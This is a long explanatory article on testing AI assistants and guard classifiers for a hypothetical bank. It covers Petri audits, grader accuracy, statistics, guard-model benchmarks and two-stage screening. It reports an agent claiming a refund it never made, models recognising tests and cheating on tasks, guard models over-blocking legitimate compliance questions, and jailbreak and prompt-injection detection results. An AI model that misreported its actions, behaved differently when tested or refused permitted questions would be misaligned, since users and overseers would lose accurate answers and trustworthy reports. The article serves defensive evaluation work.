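An assistant that refuses to recommend a fund in its first reply may recommend one in its sixth. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests whole conversations. The tester describes a scenario in ordinary language. A model called the auditor then plays the user, simulates the results of any tool calls and adapts its messages to the replies. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Afterwards, a judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception.

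Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to Petri, an AI testing tool. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that the nonprofit Meridian Labs took over its development in May 2026.

Petri runs on Inspect, a general framework from the UK AI Security Institute. An Inspect test consists of a dataset, a solver (the procedure that produces a reply, including any tools) and a scorer. The bank could write its investment tests in this form and later replace the model or the grader without rewriting the rest.

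Petri's conversations differ from run to run, which helps it find new failures but makes it harder to compare two versions of an assistant. For that, the bank needs a fixed set of tests, and it can add tests for the failures Petri finds.

### Testing the application as well as its model

A developer's published test results describe a model without the system prompt, documents and tools that a bank adds when it builds an assistant. An assistant built on a very accurate model can still quote last year's overdraft fee if its search retrieves an old page. Conversely, a model that readily recommends shares may do no harm if an output guardrail catches the recommendation. Tests of an agent also have to examine its tool calls, because the agent can report a refund that it never made.

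Testing the whole application measures how often it fails but doesn't locate the fault. IMDA recommends also testing the components separately, or switching one off and repeating the test. These checks are useful even when the answers are right, because an application sometimes retrieves irrelevant documents and still answers correctly, and it may get the next question wrong.

At Changi General Hospital in Singapore, an application summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up for each patient. The testing firm Softserve first compared the application's final output with a medical expert's answers. It then also checked the facts the model had extracted from the reports, and used ordinary code to run those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines. When a recommendation is wrong, these extra checks let the hospital tell whether the application misread the report or misapplied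 the guidelines.

### What companies reported in Singapore

The hospital took part in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Nine of the applications were in full use, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve had a human in the loop.

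Test data caused the most trouble. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) records that 13 of the 17 participants struggled to find or generate suitable data. Ten simulated unusual situations, nine used data specific to the application, and only five used ready-made benchmarks. Judge models and human reviewers were each used in 13 or 14 projects (the report's text and table disagree on which total belongs to which). Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work.

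One participant was CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspected scams sent to it on WhatsApp. The testing firm Advai tested it on 300 prompts from one public benchmark and 100 from another, which gave a quick first impression. Advai then had people write 386 prompts specifically for CheckMate, and IMDA reports that such tailored tests were essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service.

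In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, with projects lasting up to three months (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies (AI Verify Foundation, 2026). That total probably includes the original 17, since the latest group had 13 projects. The newer applications include a hiring agent and a chatbot that gives children emotional support.

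Fourtitude, which makes customer-service chatbots, took part in both programmes. In the Sandbox, it worked with the testing firm Dynamo AI on risks that included remarks about religion, race and royalty. Their main lesson was that a company can't copy guardrails from one setting to another (AI Verify Foundation, 2025).

Neither programme has revealed how well the applications performed. The pilot's organisers did not ask to see the test results, and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) states that results stay confidential, although participants publish their methods and how they decided what counted as good. The reports are therefore useful evidence of how companies test, but not of how often such applications fail or whether testing made them safer. In May 2026 Singapore announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms, which should help deployers choose a competent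 one.

### Checking the grader

A test score depends on the grader as well as the application. If the bank's grader were code that looks for the words "I can't give investment advice", it would fail a good reply such as "One of our advisers can help you with that."

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much the choice of grader affects garak's results. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and graded about 23,000 replies twice, first with garak's default detectors, which are mostly fixed rules, and then with a judge model. The two graders disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the categories, and on more than half in six of those.

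To find out which was right, Erez and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, grade the replies in those 22 categories using a more careful procedure. The default detectors agreed with GPT-5.2 72% of the time, and the judge agreed with it 89% of the time. In the category that tests whether a model goes along with misleading claims, the default detector agreed only 2% of the time. But the judge did worse than fixed rules in four categories, and using it throughout added $5.25 to the cost of a scan.

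These accuracy figures compare one model with another. As a check on GPT-5.2 itself, one of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand, and the model agreed with 93% of the labels. Two graders can agree often just because most replies fall into the same class, so Erez and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.85, which is high, but it comes from one person's labels on general attacks, so it doesn't show that the same model could apply a bank's definition of investment advice.

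The study used garak 0.13.2, and the scanner has since reached version 0.18.0. Its developers now test some detectors against replies labelled by people and models (garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*). When those results are available for a detector, garak widens the margin of error on its scores to allow for the detector's mistakes. Otherwise, it calculates the margin as if the detector made none.

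The bank should check its own judge in the same way. Compliance staff would label a few hundred replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the bank would count wrong passes and wrong fails separately. Low base rates cause the same problem here as with guardrails. A judge that wrongly fails 2% of acceptable replies will report about eight failures in 400 tests even if the assistant never breaks the policy. Wrong passes are again harder to find, so the labelled sample needs plenty of real violations.

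IMDA notes that judges may also favour longer answers or grade the same reply differently on different runs. If the bank switches judges, it has to regrade the old replies before comparing versions. Two vendors' attack success rates are also hard to compare unless both used the same prompts, number of attempts and grader. *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* argues that many published comparisons of these rates are "apples-to-oranges" or rest on poor measurements.

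### Deciding whether a change helped

Suppose that the bank's assistant fails 12 of 400 tests. Staff rewrite the system prompt and draw 400 new tests of the same kind, and this time the assistant fails 5. The failure rate has dropped from 3% to 1.25%, an improvement of 1.75 percentage points. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 400 + 0.0125 × 0.9875 / 400) ≈ 0.0102

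or about 1.02 percentage points. Going two standard errors either side of 1.75 gives an approximate 95% interval from −0.3 to 3.8 points. The interval includes zero, so the test has not shown an improvement. The new prompt may have helped a lot, or it may have made the assistant slightly worse. Even so, a 98% threshold would have rejected the first version and accepted the second.

If the true failure rates were 3% and 1.25%, the bank would need about 1,100 tests in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sending 80 prompts five times each gives less information than sending 400 different prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

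The bank can learn more from 400 tests by running the same ones before and after the change and looking only at those whose results changed. Suppose seven tests that failed before now pass, and none that passed before now fail. If the new prompt made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all seven would go the same way only about 1.6% of the time. That is fairly good evidence of an improvement. But if staff wrote the new prompt while looking at the 12 failures, they may have fixed those particular requests and little else.

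Catching very rare failures takes far more tests. An article by the firm Guardrails AI in the AI Verify Foundation report gives about 10,000 prompts as the number needed to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, and IMDA repeats the figure. The figure is wrong, because 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing even one such failure. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts.

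### Leaked tests, recognised tests and real customers

Developers train models on text from the web, which may include published tests and their answers. A model can then score well from memory. *But Disagrees*, a set of slides by the Microsoft researcher de Wynter, lists contaminated and gamed benchmarks among the flaws of current testing. Some organisations respond by restricting access to their tests. For example, the security firm Lakera provides its prompt injection benchmark only on request. This protects the test but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

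The bank's own tests stay private if it keeps them off public websites and its contract forbids the model's developer from training on the prompts the bank sends. But each time staff adjust the assistant to fix a failure on those tests, the score becomes a less reliable measure of how it handles other requests. The bank should therefore keep a second set of tests that the people improving the assistant never see, use it only for release decisions, and replace it from time to time.

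A model can still recognise a private test, because new questions can look artificial. If it then behaves better, its score will be too optimistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. Their measure of how hard it was to tell test conversations from real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' rate of cheating on the tasks did not change significantly, so in this case the artificial tests do not seem to have hidden much cheating.

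Dish, an add-on for Petri, similarly runs tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software (Anthropic). A deployer already has both for its own application, so the bank can test its actual assistant, using plausible accounts and transactions instead of a customer called "Test User" with a balance of exactly $1,000.

Even a realistic test set can't be assumed to have the same mix of requests as live traffic, and the difference affects the measured failure rate. Suppose that half of the 400 tests in the first run concerned investments, and that the assistant failed 10 of those 200 but only 2 of the 200 on other subjects. Its failure rate on the test set is 3%. If only 2% of real messages concern investments, it would fail on about 1.1% of them overall. The test set could also understate the failure rate if customers often ask about something that the tests barely cover. The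 bank should report a score for each kind of request and weight each score by how often customers make that kind of request.

Repeating the tests catches later changes, including those to a model that runs on its developer's servers. IMDA recommends rerunning the same tests after any significant change to the application, plus a smaller selection at regular intervals. After a change to the system prompt, the bank should run the full set, because a fix for one failure can cause others. Automation makes this easy enough to do routinely. For example, Red Hat offers a pipeline that starts a garak scan with a single command. But the same 400 questions will miss the same failures every time, so the bank also needs new questions drawn from customers' complaints and samples of live conversations.

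## Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

A guard model checks messages and draft replies in live traffic, and can sometimes stop the bank's assistant from breaking the investment policy. The bank's tests only estimate how often the assistant breaks it.

### From text to a score

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and many guard models use these probabilities to classify text.

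Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, describe the calculation in IBM's guard model. The software puts the customer's message into a template with a definition of one risk. The template ends by asking whether the message is harmful under that definition, and allows only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. The software then looks at the 20 most probable next tokens and adds up the probabilities of all the variants of "yes", such as "Yes" and "YES", and separately those of "no". If the totals are *Y* and *N*, the risk score is

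*Y* / (*Y* + *N*).

Suppose a customer asks, "Which of your funds would you pick in my place?", and the totals are 0.72 for "yes" and 0.18 for "no". The score is 0.8. The bank blocks this message if its threshold is 0.5 but lets it through if the threshold is 0.9.

The same model can therefore flag more or less content depending on the threshold the deployer picks. In IBM's own 2024 tests on public datasets, the 8-billion-parameter version caught 73.5% of harmful items at a threshold of 0.5. When IBM set the threshold to flag about 10% of harmless items, the model caught 68% of the harmful ones. The French developer Mistral lets customers of its hosted moderation service set a separate threshold for each category, and recommends using the raw scores if, for example, false alarms are the main concern.

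A classifier's score can be read as the probability of a violation only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are violations. A classifier calibrated on a test set in which half the messages break the rules will give scores that are much too high for a bank where almost none do. The bank should choose its threshold based on results from its own traffic.

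### Built-in categories and supplied policies

Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard learned their categories of harmful content in training. Llama Guard labels text safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", and the deployer decides whether to treat it as a violation. Such models can be used immediately for common problems like violence or hate speech. But a fixed category is unlikely to match the distinction a bank's lawyers make between explaining an index fund and recommending one, and the bank can't change the category without collecting examples and retraining the model.

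Other guard models take the policy as part of their input. One is gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in October 2025 in 120b and 20b versions. It receives the policy as its system prompt and the text to check as the user's message, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a label in the format the policy specifies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts for the policy: instructions on how to answer, definitions, criteria for what violates the policy and what doesn't, and four to six short examples of borderline cases. It advises against words like "usually" and tells deployers to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. IBM's policy template has no field for this order of precedence.

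The guide recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, although the model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens. Adding more policies to the same prompt slightly lowers accuracy. The main attraction is that the bank can change a rule and enforce the new version the same day.

Granite Guardian 4.1 has built-in criteria and accepts the deployer's own. Ollama, which distributes open-weight models, lists it as English-only and warns that custom criteria need testing before production use. The model suits monitoring and spot checks better than applications that need a result quickly. For those, IBM offers a smaller model, with 38 million parameters, that recognises only hate, abuse and profanity.

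Mistral released its own policy-reading model, Shieldstral, in August 2026. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* describes a small classifier that checks text and images against a policy written in ordinary language and returns a single score, without writing any reasoning first. Deployers have to run it on their own machines, according to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Mistral built it to screen its own fine-tuning data and moderate its Vibe product.

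| Guard model | Where the rules come from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Categories learned in training | Safe or unsafe |
| Qwen3Guard | Categories learned in training | Safe, controversial or unsafe |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | Built-in criteria or the deployer's own | Yes or no |
| Shieldstral | The deployer's policy | A continuous score |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | The deployer's policy | Written reasoning, then a label |

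### How accurately models apply a written policy

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an item as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all of them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the 120b version got 46.3% of items right and the 20b version 43.6%. The much larger general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and the unmodified gpt-oss-120b scored 32.5%. OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, scored highest at 52.2%.

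The 46.3% score comes from a strict measure, which counts an item as correct only if the model judges it correctly under every policy. With ten policies per item and independent errors, a model that judged each policy correctly 92.6% of the time would get all ten right for only 46% of items. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used. The figures are good for comparing the models, but a bank with a single investment policy can't use them to predict its own error rate.

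The differences were small on two older public test sets. OpenAI reports F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, the 120b model scored 82.9% and gpt-5-thinking scored 79.8%. On ToxicChat, a collection of real questions to a chatbot, the 120b model scored 79.3% and gpt-5-thinking scored 81.0%.

OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so training one may be worth the effort for a complex risk. It also says gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to run easily on all of a platform's content.

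*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of the same skill. It contains 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including fraud, privacy and specialised advice, with three policies for each. The model has to list exactly which rules the conversation breaks. The easiest policies have about 16 independent rules. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, which brings the average to about 29 rules. The hardest level uses invented terminology for similar rules, so that a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training.

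Zhang and colleagues gave some models the whole policy at once and also had them judge one rule at a time. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which the list was exactly correct.

| | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
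| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall results of the ten general-purpose models in the study. The most useful result for a deployer is probably gpt-oss-safeguard's improvement from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model evidently can apply a rule with an exception but struggles to find the relevant exceptions among 29 rules. The improvement required judging each rule separately, which takes many more calls to the model, and the researchers had already worked out which context belonged with which rule. The bank could do the same by writing each exception into the rule it modifies and running a separate check for each important rule.

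The exact-match scores overstate the danger in one respect. A typical conversation in the test breaks five or six rules, and a guard model that finds only four of them scores zero despite having ample reason to block. The bank would still care about the rules the model missed if one of them required a transfer to a human and the others only a polite refusal.

Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the labels. Other language models wrote the policies and determined the correct answers, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with them more than 90% of the time. With 16 rules per conversation, a labelling error rate of just 1% per rule would make about 15% of the answer lists wrong, but that wouldn't explain scores as low as 2%.

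When the models made mistakes on independent rules, they often matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker had negated it. A guard with this weakness might flag the bank's assistant for writing "I can't tell you to buy our balanced fund."

### Checking a reply against the documents

An assistant can follow every content rule and still quote the wrong overdraft fee. Granite Guardian has a groundedness criterion for such errors. The deployer gives the model the retrieved documents and the draft reply, and the model checks whether the reply makes any claim that the documents contradict or don't support. Two related criteria cover whether the documents are relevant to the question and whether the reply answers it.

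In an example from IBM's documentation, a source document about Andy Warhol's film *Eat* states that Jonas Mekas first showed the film on 16 July 1964 and that Mekas was born on 24 December 1922. The reply being checked gives his date of birth as the date of the screening. Granite Guardian identifies the two relevant sentences, explains the error and outputs "yes", meaning that the risk is present. This kind of error is easy to overlook because every part of the false sentence appears somewhere in the source.

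In their 2024 tests, Padhi and colleagues measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.854 for groundedness, which means the model gives a randomly chosen unsupported text a higher risk score than a randomly chosen supported one about 85% of the time. The nine test sets consisted of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases, so the bank would need to run its own tests with questions about fees.

A groundedness check compares a reply only with the retrieved documents, so a reply that states an outdated fee would pass if the fee came from an outdated page.

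The wording of a custom criterion can also reverse the result. *GraniteGuardian*, Mozilla.ai's documentation page on using the model from Python, explains that the company's software treats a "yes" from the model as a violation and rejects the text. If the bank wrote its criterion as "the reply agrees with the fee page", the software would reject correct replies and accept wrong ones.

Adding retrieved documents can also change other verdicts. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages should have made no difference, but they changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. The effect varied a lot between models. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict in 24% of cases,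 and about nine in ten of those changes were from right to wrong.

The models also changed 8.4% of their verdicts when they judged replies. Of 150 changes labelled by hand, 64% were from right to wrong. One added passage was enough to cause most of the effect. Neither more reasoning nor a prompt that warned the model about the added text helped much.

The bank can avoid part of the problem by checking the customer's message before the application attaches documents to it, and checking the documents separately for hidden instructions. A groundedness check needs the reply and the documents together, so the bank should run it separately from the check for harmful content.

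### BELLS-O: 33 systems compared

Vendors publish many figures for their own products. For example, Guardrails AI, which sells guardrails, publishes the AI Guardrails Index, a comparison of 24 systems in which its own products lead most categories. The broadest independent comparison is *BELLS-O*, by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom is a guardrail vendor. The UK AI Security Institute supported the work with a grant.

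The study tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including specialised guard models and general-purpose models prompted to act as guards. It measured detection rate, false-positive rate, delay and cost on three tasks: content moderation of users' requests and models' replies, detection of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions), and detection of prompt injection. The next table lists the system with the highest detection rate on each task, along with those whose rates were not significantly different.

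| Task and system | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Moderating requests** | | | | | |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.129 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.029 |
| **Moderating replies** | | | | | |
| Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.014 |
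| Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.950 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.107 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Specialised | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.243 |
| **Detecting jailbreaks** | | | | | |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| **Detecting prompt injection** | | | | | |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 | Free tier |
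| PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 | $0.019 |

On content moderation, the best specialised and general-purpose systems caught 93% to 96% of violations, with no significant difference between the two types. The median specialised system was about five times faster than the median general-purpose one. Part of that gap arises because the timings for models that Waibl and colleagues ran themselves exclude network delays. When both types ran on a provider's servers, specialised systems were still about three times faster. Cost depended more on how a model ran than on its type. Qwen3Guard's cost fell from $0.129 to $0.004 per 1,000 requests when it processed them in batches.

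Lakera Guard detected the most jailbreaks but is a poor choice for the task, because it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests phrased like attacks. Ordinary customers rarely write that way, so the figure doesn't show how much of a bank's traffic it would block, but it suggests that the product reacts to a message's style more than its purpose. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 15.9%. The median false-positive rate on this task was 50.4% for specialised systems and 14.2% for general-purpose ones.

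Newer general-purpose models mostly raised fewer false alarms but did not catch more harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless requests, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while its detection rate hardly changed. Of the 19 systems tested on jailbreaks, 17 caught less than half of one kind of disguised text.

The order reversed again on prompt injection, with PIGuard and Lakera Guard well ahead of the best general-purpose model, which caught 69.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to the general-purpose models, because they were told to look for harmful content and their instructions didn't mention injection.

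In the researchers' first run, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of violations and beat the other systems by a wide margin. But a Mistral model had generated some of the test prompts, and the researchers suspected that the small model was recognising that model's style. After they had other models rephrase those prompts, the small model's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. A bank that generates its own test prompts should use a model unrelated to the guard it is testing.

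BELLS-O doesn't cover live traffic, agents or attacks spread over several messages, and its moderation prompts include no borderline cases. Its false-positive rates for moderation come from only 300 harmless prompts, so a system that flags none of them could still have a true false-positive rate of about 1%.

Guard models also do better on some kinds of text than others. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on users' prompts, final answers and the reasoning that some models write before answering. Fourteen scored highest on prompts, lower on final answers and lowest on reasoning. PolyGuard-8B, for example, had F1 scores of 91.2% on prompts, 84.2% on final answers and 82.6% on reasoning. A model's reasoning can contain harmful instructions even when its answer is a refusal, so a deployer that shows or stores the reasoning has to check it as well.

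Wu and colleagues also asked the guard models to quote the passage that justified each verdict. The best model scored between 12% and 15% on overlap with the correct passages. Some of the mismatch may come from quoting too much or too little, but the bank shouldn't show these quotations to a customer or an auditor as the reason for a block.

### Unfamiliar prompts

A guard model's accuracy on published prompts can greatly overstate its accuracy on new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. WildGuard fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by only 6.5 points, but its accuracy on the public prompts was 56.2%.

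Part of this drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, against only 10 of the new ones, so a model that flags few prompts scores better on the public set. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's totals imply that the share of harmful prompts it caught barely changed, from about 22% in the public set to 19% in the new one. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives about 91% and 29%, so it was much worse at catching the new harmful prompts.

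One explanation is leakage, since the public prompts had been online for some time and developers may have trained their guard models on them.

The new prompts were also harder. The public ones tend to ask outright for something harmful, whereas Young wrote many of the new ones to look like ordinary business or research questions. One example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a bank's own security staff might also ask. A guard model might let such a prompt through because its categories don't cover the harm, or because the words alone don't reveal any. Even a model that had never seen a public test would probably do worse on the new prompts than on the public ones.

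BELLS-O offers some evidence that difficulty matters a lot. Its researchers wrote or generated about 60% of its harmful requests themselves, and made them blunt. Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the whole set, so it must have caught at least nine in ten of the new requests. Evidently it can catch new prompts when the harm is obvious. A cleaner test would use new prompts that match the public ones in bluntness and subject, so that only novelty differed. Young doesn't claim to have proved leakage, and puts the margin of error on the new prompts at about eight points.

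Whatever the cause, a bank can't expect 91% against people who phrase their requests carefully. Young recommends that deployers test guard models on prompts from outside public benchmarks.

Two of the models sometimes gave a long conversational reply instead of a label. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model did this 13.6% of the time, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did it 11.1% of the time. Some of those replies contained the harmful material that the model was supposed to detect. The bank's software should accept only the expected labels and treat anything else as a failed check.

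### Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant, "Is it money laundering if my brother repays me in cash?" The question contains an alarming phrase, but it comes from someone who wants to follow the law.

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) measured how often guard models block legitimate questions. Its test set had 607 Chinese prompts about law and corporate compliance, including 238 legitimate ones. A small classification model with no training on this subject blocked 85 of the legitimate prompts (35.71%). Another model blocked 215. After training on labelled examples from the same collection, the small model blocked only one (0.42%) and classified 98.85% of all 607 prompts correctly.

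The remedy was therefore straightforward, but it lowered the model's accuracy on a general Chinese safety test from 60.33% to 56.81%. Chen recovered slightly more than this loss by mixing general examples back into the training data. These figures come from one narrow subject, and the test questions resembled the training questions, so the 0.42% wouldn't carry over to a bank in another country. The 35.71% is more widely relevant, because bank customers routinely ask about fraud, tax and stolen cards, and a test set without such questions will make almost any guard look better than it is.

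### False alarms when violations are rare

As in the example of the bank's 10,000 messages, the share of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the base rate, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate.

Suppose the bank handles a million messages, 1,000 of which violate the policy, and its guard has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The guard catches 950 violations, but it also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate messages. Only 950 of its 10,940 flags, or 8.7%, are correct.

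A guard that caught every violation would raise the share only to 9.1%, while reducing the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. The differences in detection between the leading systems in BELLS-O therefore matter less to the bank than whether their false-positive rates are nearer 1% or 0.1%, and 300 harmless prompts are too few to distinguish between those rates. The bank would need about 3,000 legitimate messages with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%. It can collect them by running the guard in shadow mode, recording its decisions on live traffic without enforcing them.

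Whether a guard is usable also depends on what happens after a flag. If the assistant answers a wrongly flagged question about fees with "I can't advise on investments, but here is our fee page", the mistake does the customer little harm. If the bank locks the customer's account, a guard whose flags are right 8.7% of the time is unusable.

### A fast check followed by a slower one

The bank could run a fast guard that uses little compute on every message, send only the flagged messages to a slower, more careful guard, and block those that the second guard also flags. If the two guards make independent errors, the combined detection rate is the product of their individual detection rates, and the same is true of the false-positive rates.

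If both guards in the million-message example have a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the slow guard receives 10,940 messages. It confirms about 903 of the 950 real violations and only 100 of the 9,990 false alarms, so 90% of the blocks are now correct. But the bank now misses 97 violations instead of 50.

The result depends heavily on how the bank arranges the two checks and on whether their errors really are independent.

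| Arrangement | Messages the slow guard checks | Violations caught, of 1,000 | Legitimate messages blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast guard alone | 0 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Slow guard confirms flags, independent errors | 10,940 | 903 | 100 | 90% |
| Slow guard confirms flags but repeats 30% of the false alarms | 10,940 | 903 | 2,997 | 23% |
| Fast guard flags more (99% detection, 10% false positives), slow guard confirms | 100,890 | 941 | 999 | 48% |
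| Either guard can block by itself | 1,000,000 | 998 | 19,880 | 4.8% |

It is optimistic to assume that the two guards make mistakes independently. Both could wrongly flag the money-laundering question for the same reason, as the row with repeated false alarms illustrates. The bank should measure the slow guard's false-positive rate on messages that the fast guard has wrongly flagged, because the rate on ordinary messages will be misleadingly low.

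Setting the fast guard to flag more recovers most of the lost violations but gives the slow one more work. OpenAI uses this arrangement, with small classifiers tuned to miss very little selecting the content that Safety Reasoner examines. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in the background while the user continues, and OpenAI can still step in if it finds something unsafe.

By contrast, letting either guard block by itself catches nearly everything but doubles the number of legitimate customers who can't get an answer. A company that keeps adding guards this way can end up with an assistant that is very annoying to use, even if each guard is reasonable alone.

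Checking in two stages also saves money and time. At the price Waibl and colleagues recorded for GPT-5.2 on replies, checking a million messages would cost about $950. Checking only the 10,940 that a fast guard flagged would cost about $10, plus the cost of the fast guard, and about 1% of customers would wait the extra second.

Chen's system uses a different rule to decide which messages go to the slow model. If the fast classifier's confidence is at least 0.70, its verdict stands, whether that is to block or to allow. All other messages go to the slow model, which can then catch violations that the fast classifier would have allowed with low confidence. This works only if the fast classifier's confidence reflects its accuracy, since a mistake made with high confidence never reaches the slow model. Before Chen calibrated the system, the fast classifier's confidence differed from its accuracy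 by 13 percentage points on average.

In a live test with 130 messages, the cascade's smaller classifier decided 123, and the system's mean response time was 41.6 milliseconds. The larger model was faster by itself, at 21.8 milliseconds, because it ran on a specialised chip while the smaller one ran on an ordinary processor. The cascade reduced the load on the specialised chip but increased the average wait. Deployers can check whether the smaller model is faster by timing both on their own hardware.

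### Attackers who can study the guard

All of these rates apply to messages from people who can't experiment on the guard beforehand. When a guard's weights are public, anyone can download it and try messages in private until one gets past.

In *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that some experts feared the release of gpt-oss-safeguard would give companies a false sense of security. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, said that open models help attackers as well as defenders and make it easier to find ways around similar safeguards. Attacks developed on an open model sometimes also work on closed ones.

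Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute replied that sharing defences may hurt in the short term but makes them stronger in the long run, because more researchers can find and fix the weaknesses. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers will succeed anyway. He said that he and colleagues had accidentally found a method that got past the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. On this view, publishing a guard does little harm and gives companies a way to stop less determined attackers.

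Mavroudis's argument applies only to deployers that install the improved versions, and the bank could easily keep the same guard for two years. Trager's argument is more convincing, but it also supports part of the objection. If determined attackers also get past closed guards, a bank that relies on any classifier to stop them has a false sense of security.

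## Rules and permission limits for AI agents

A guard model classifies text, but whether an action is harmful often depends on facts that aren't in the text. Suppose the bank's assistant generates the tool call `refund_fee("F-7730")`. Nothing in the call is offensive or off topic, but whether the refund is legitimate depends on whose account the fee came from, and only the bank's records show that. The bank can correct a bad reply in its next message, but it may not be able to reverse a payment or a deletion.

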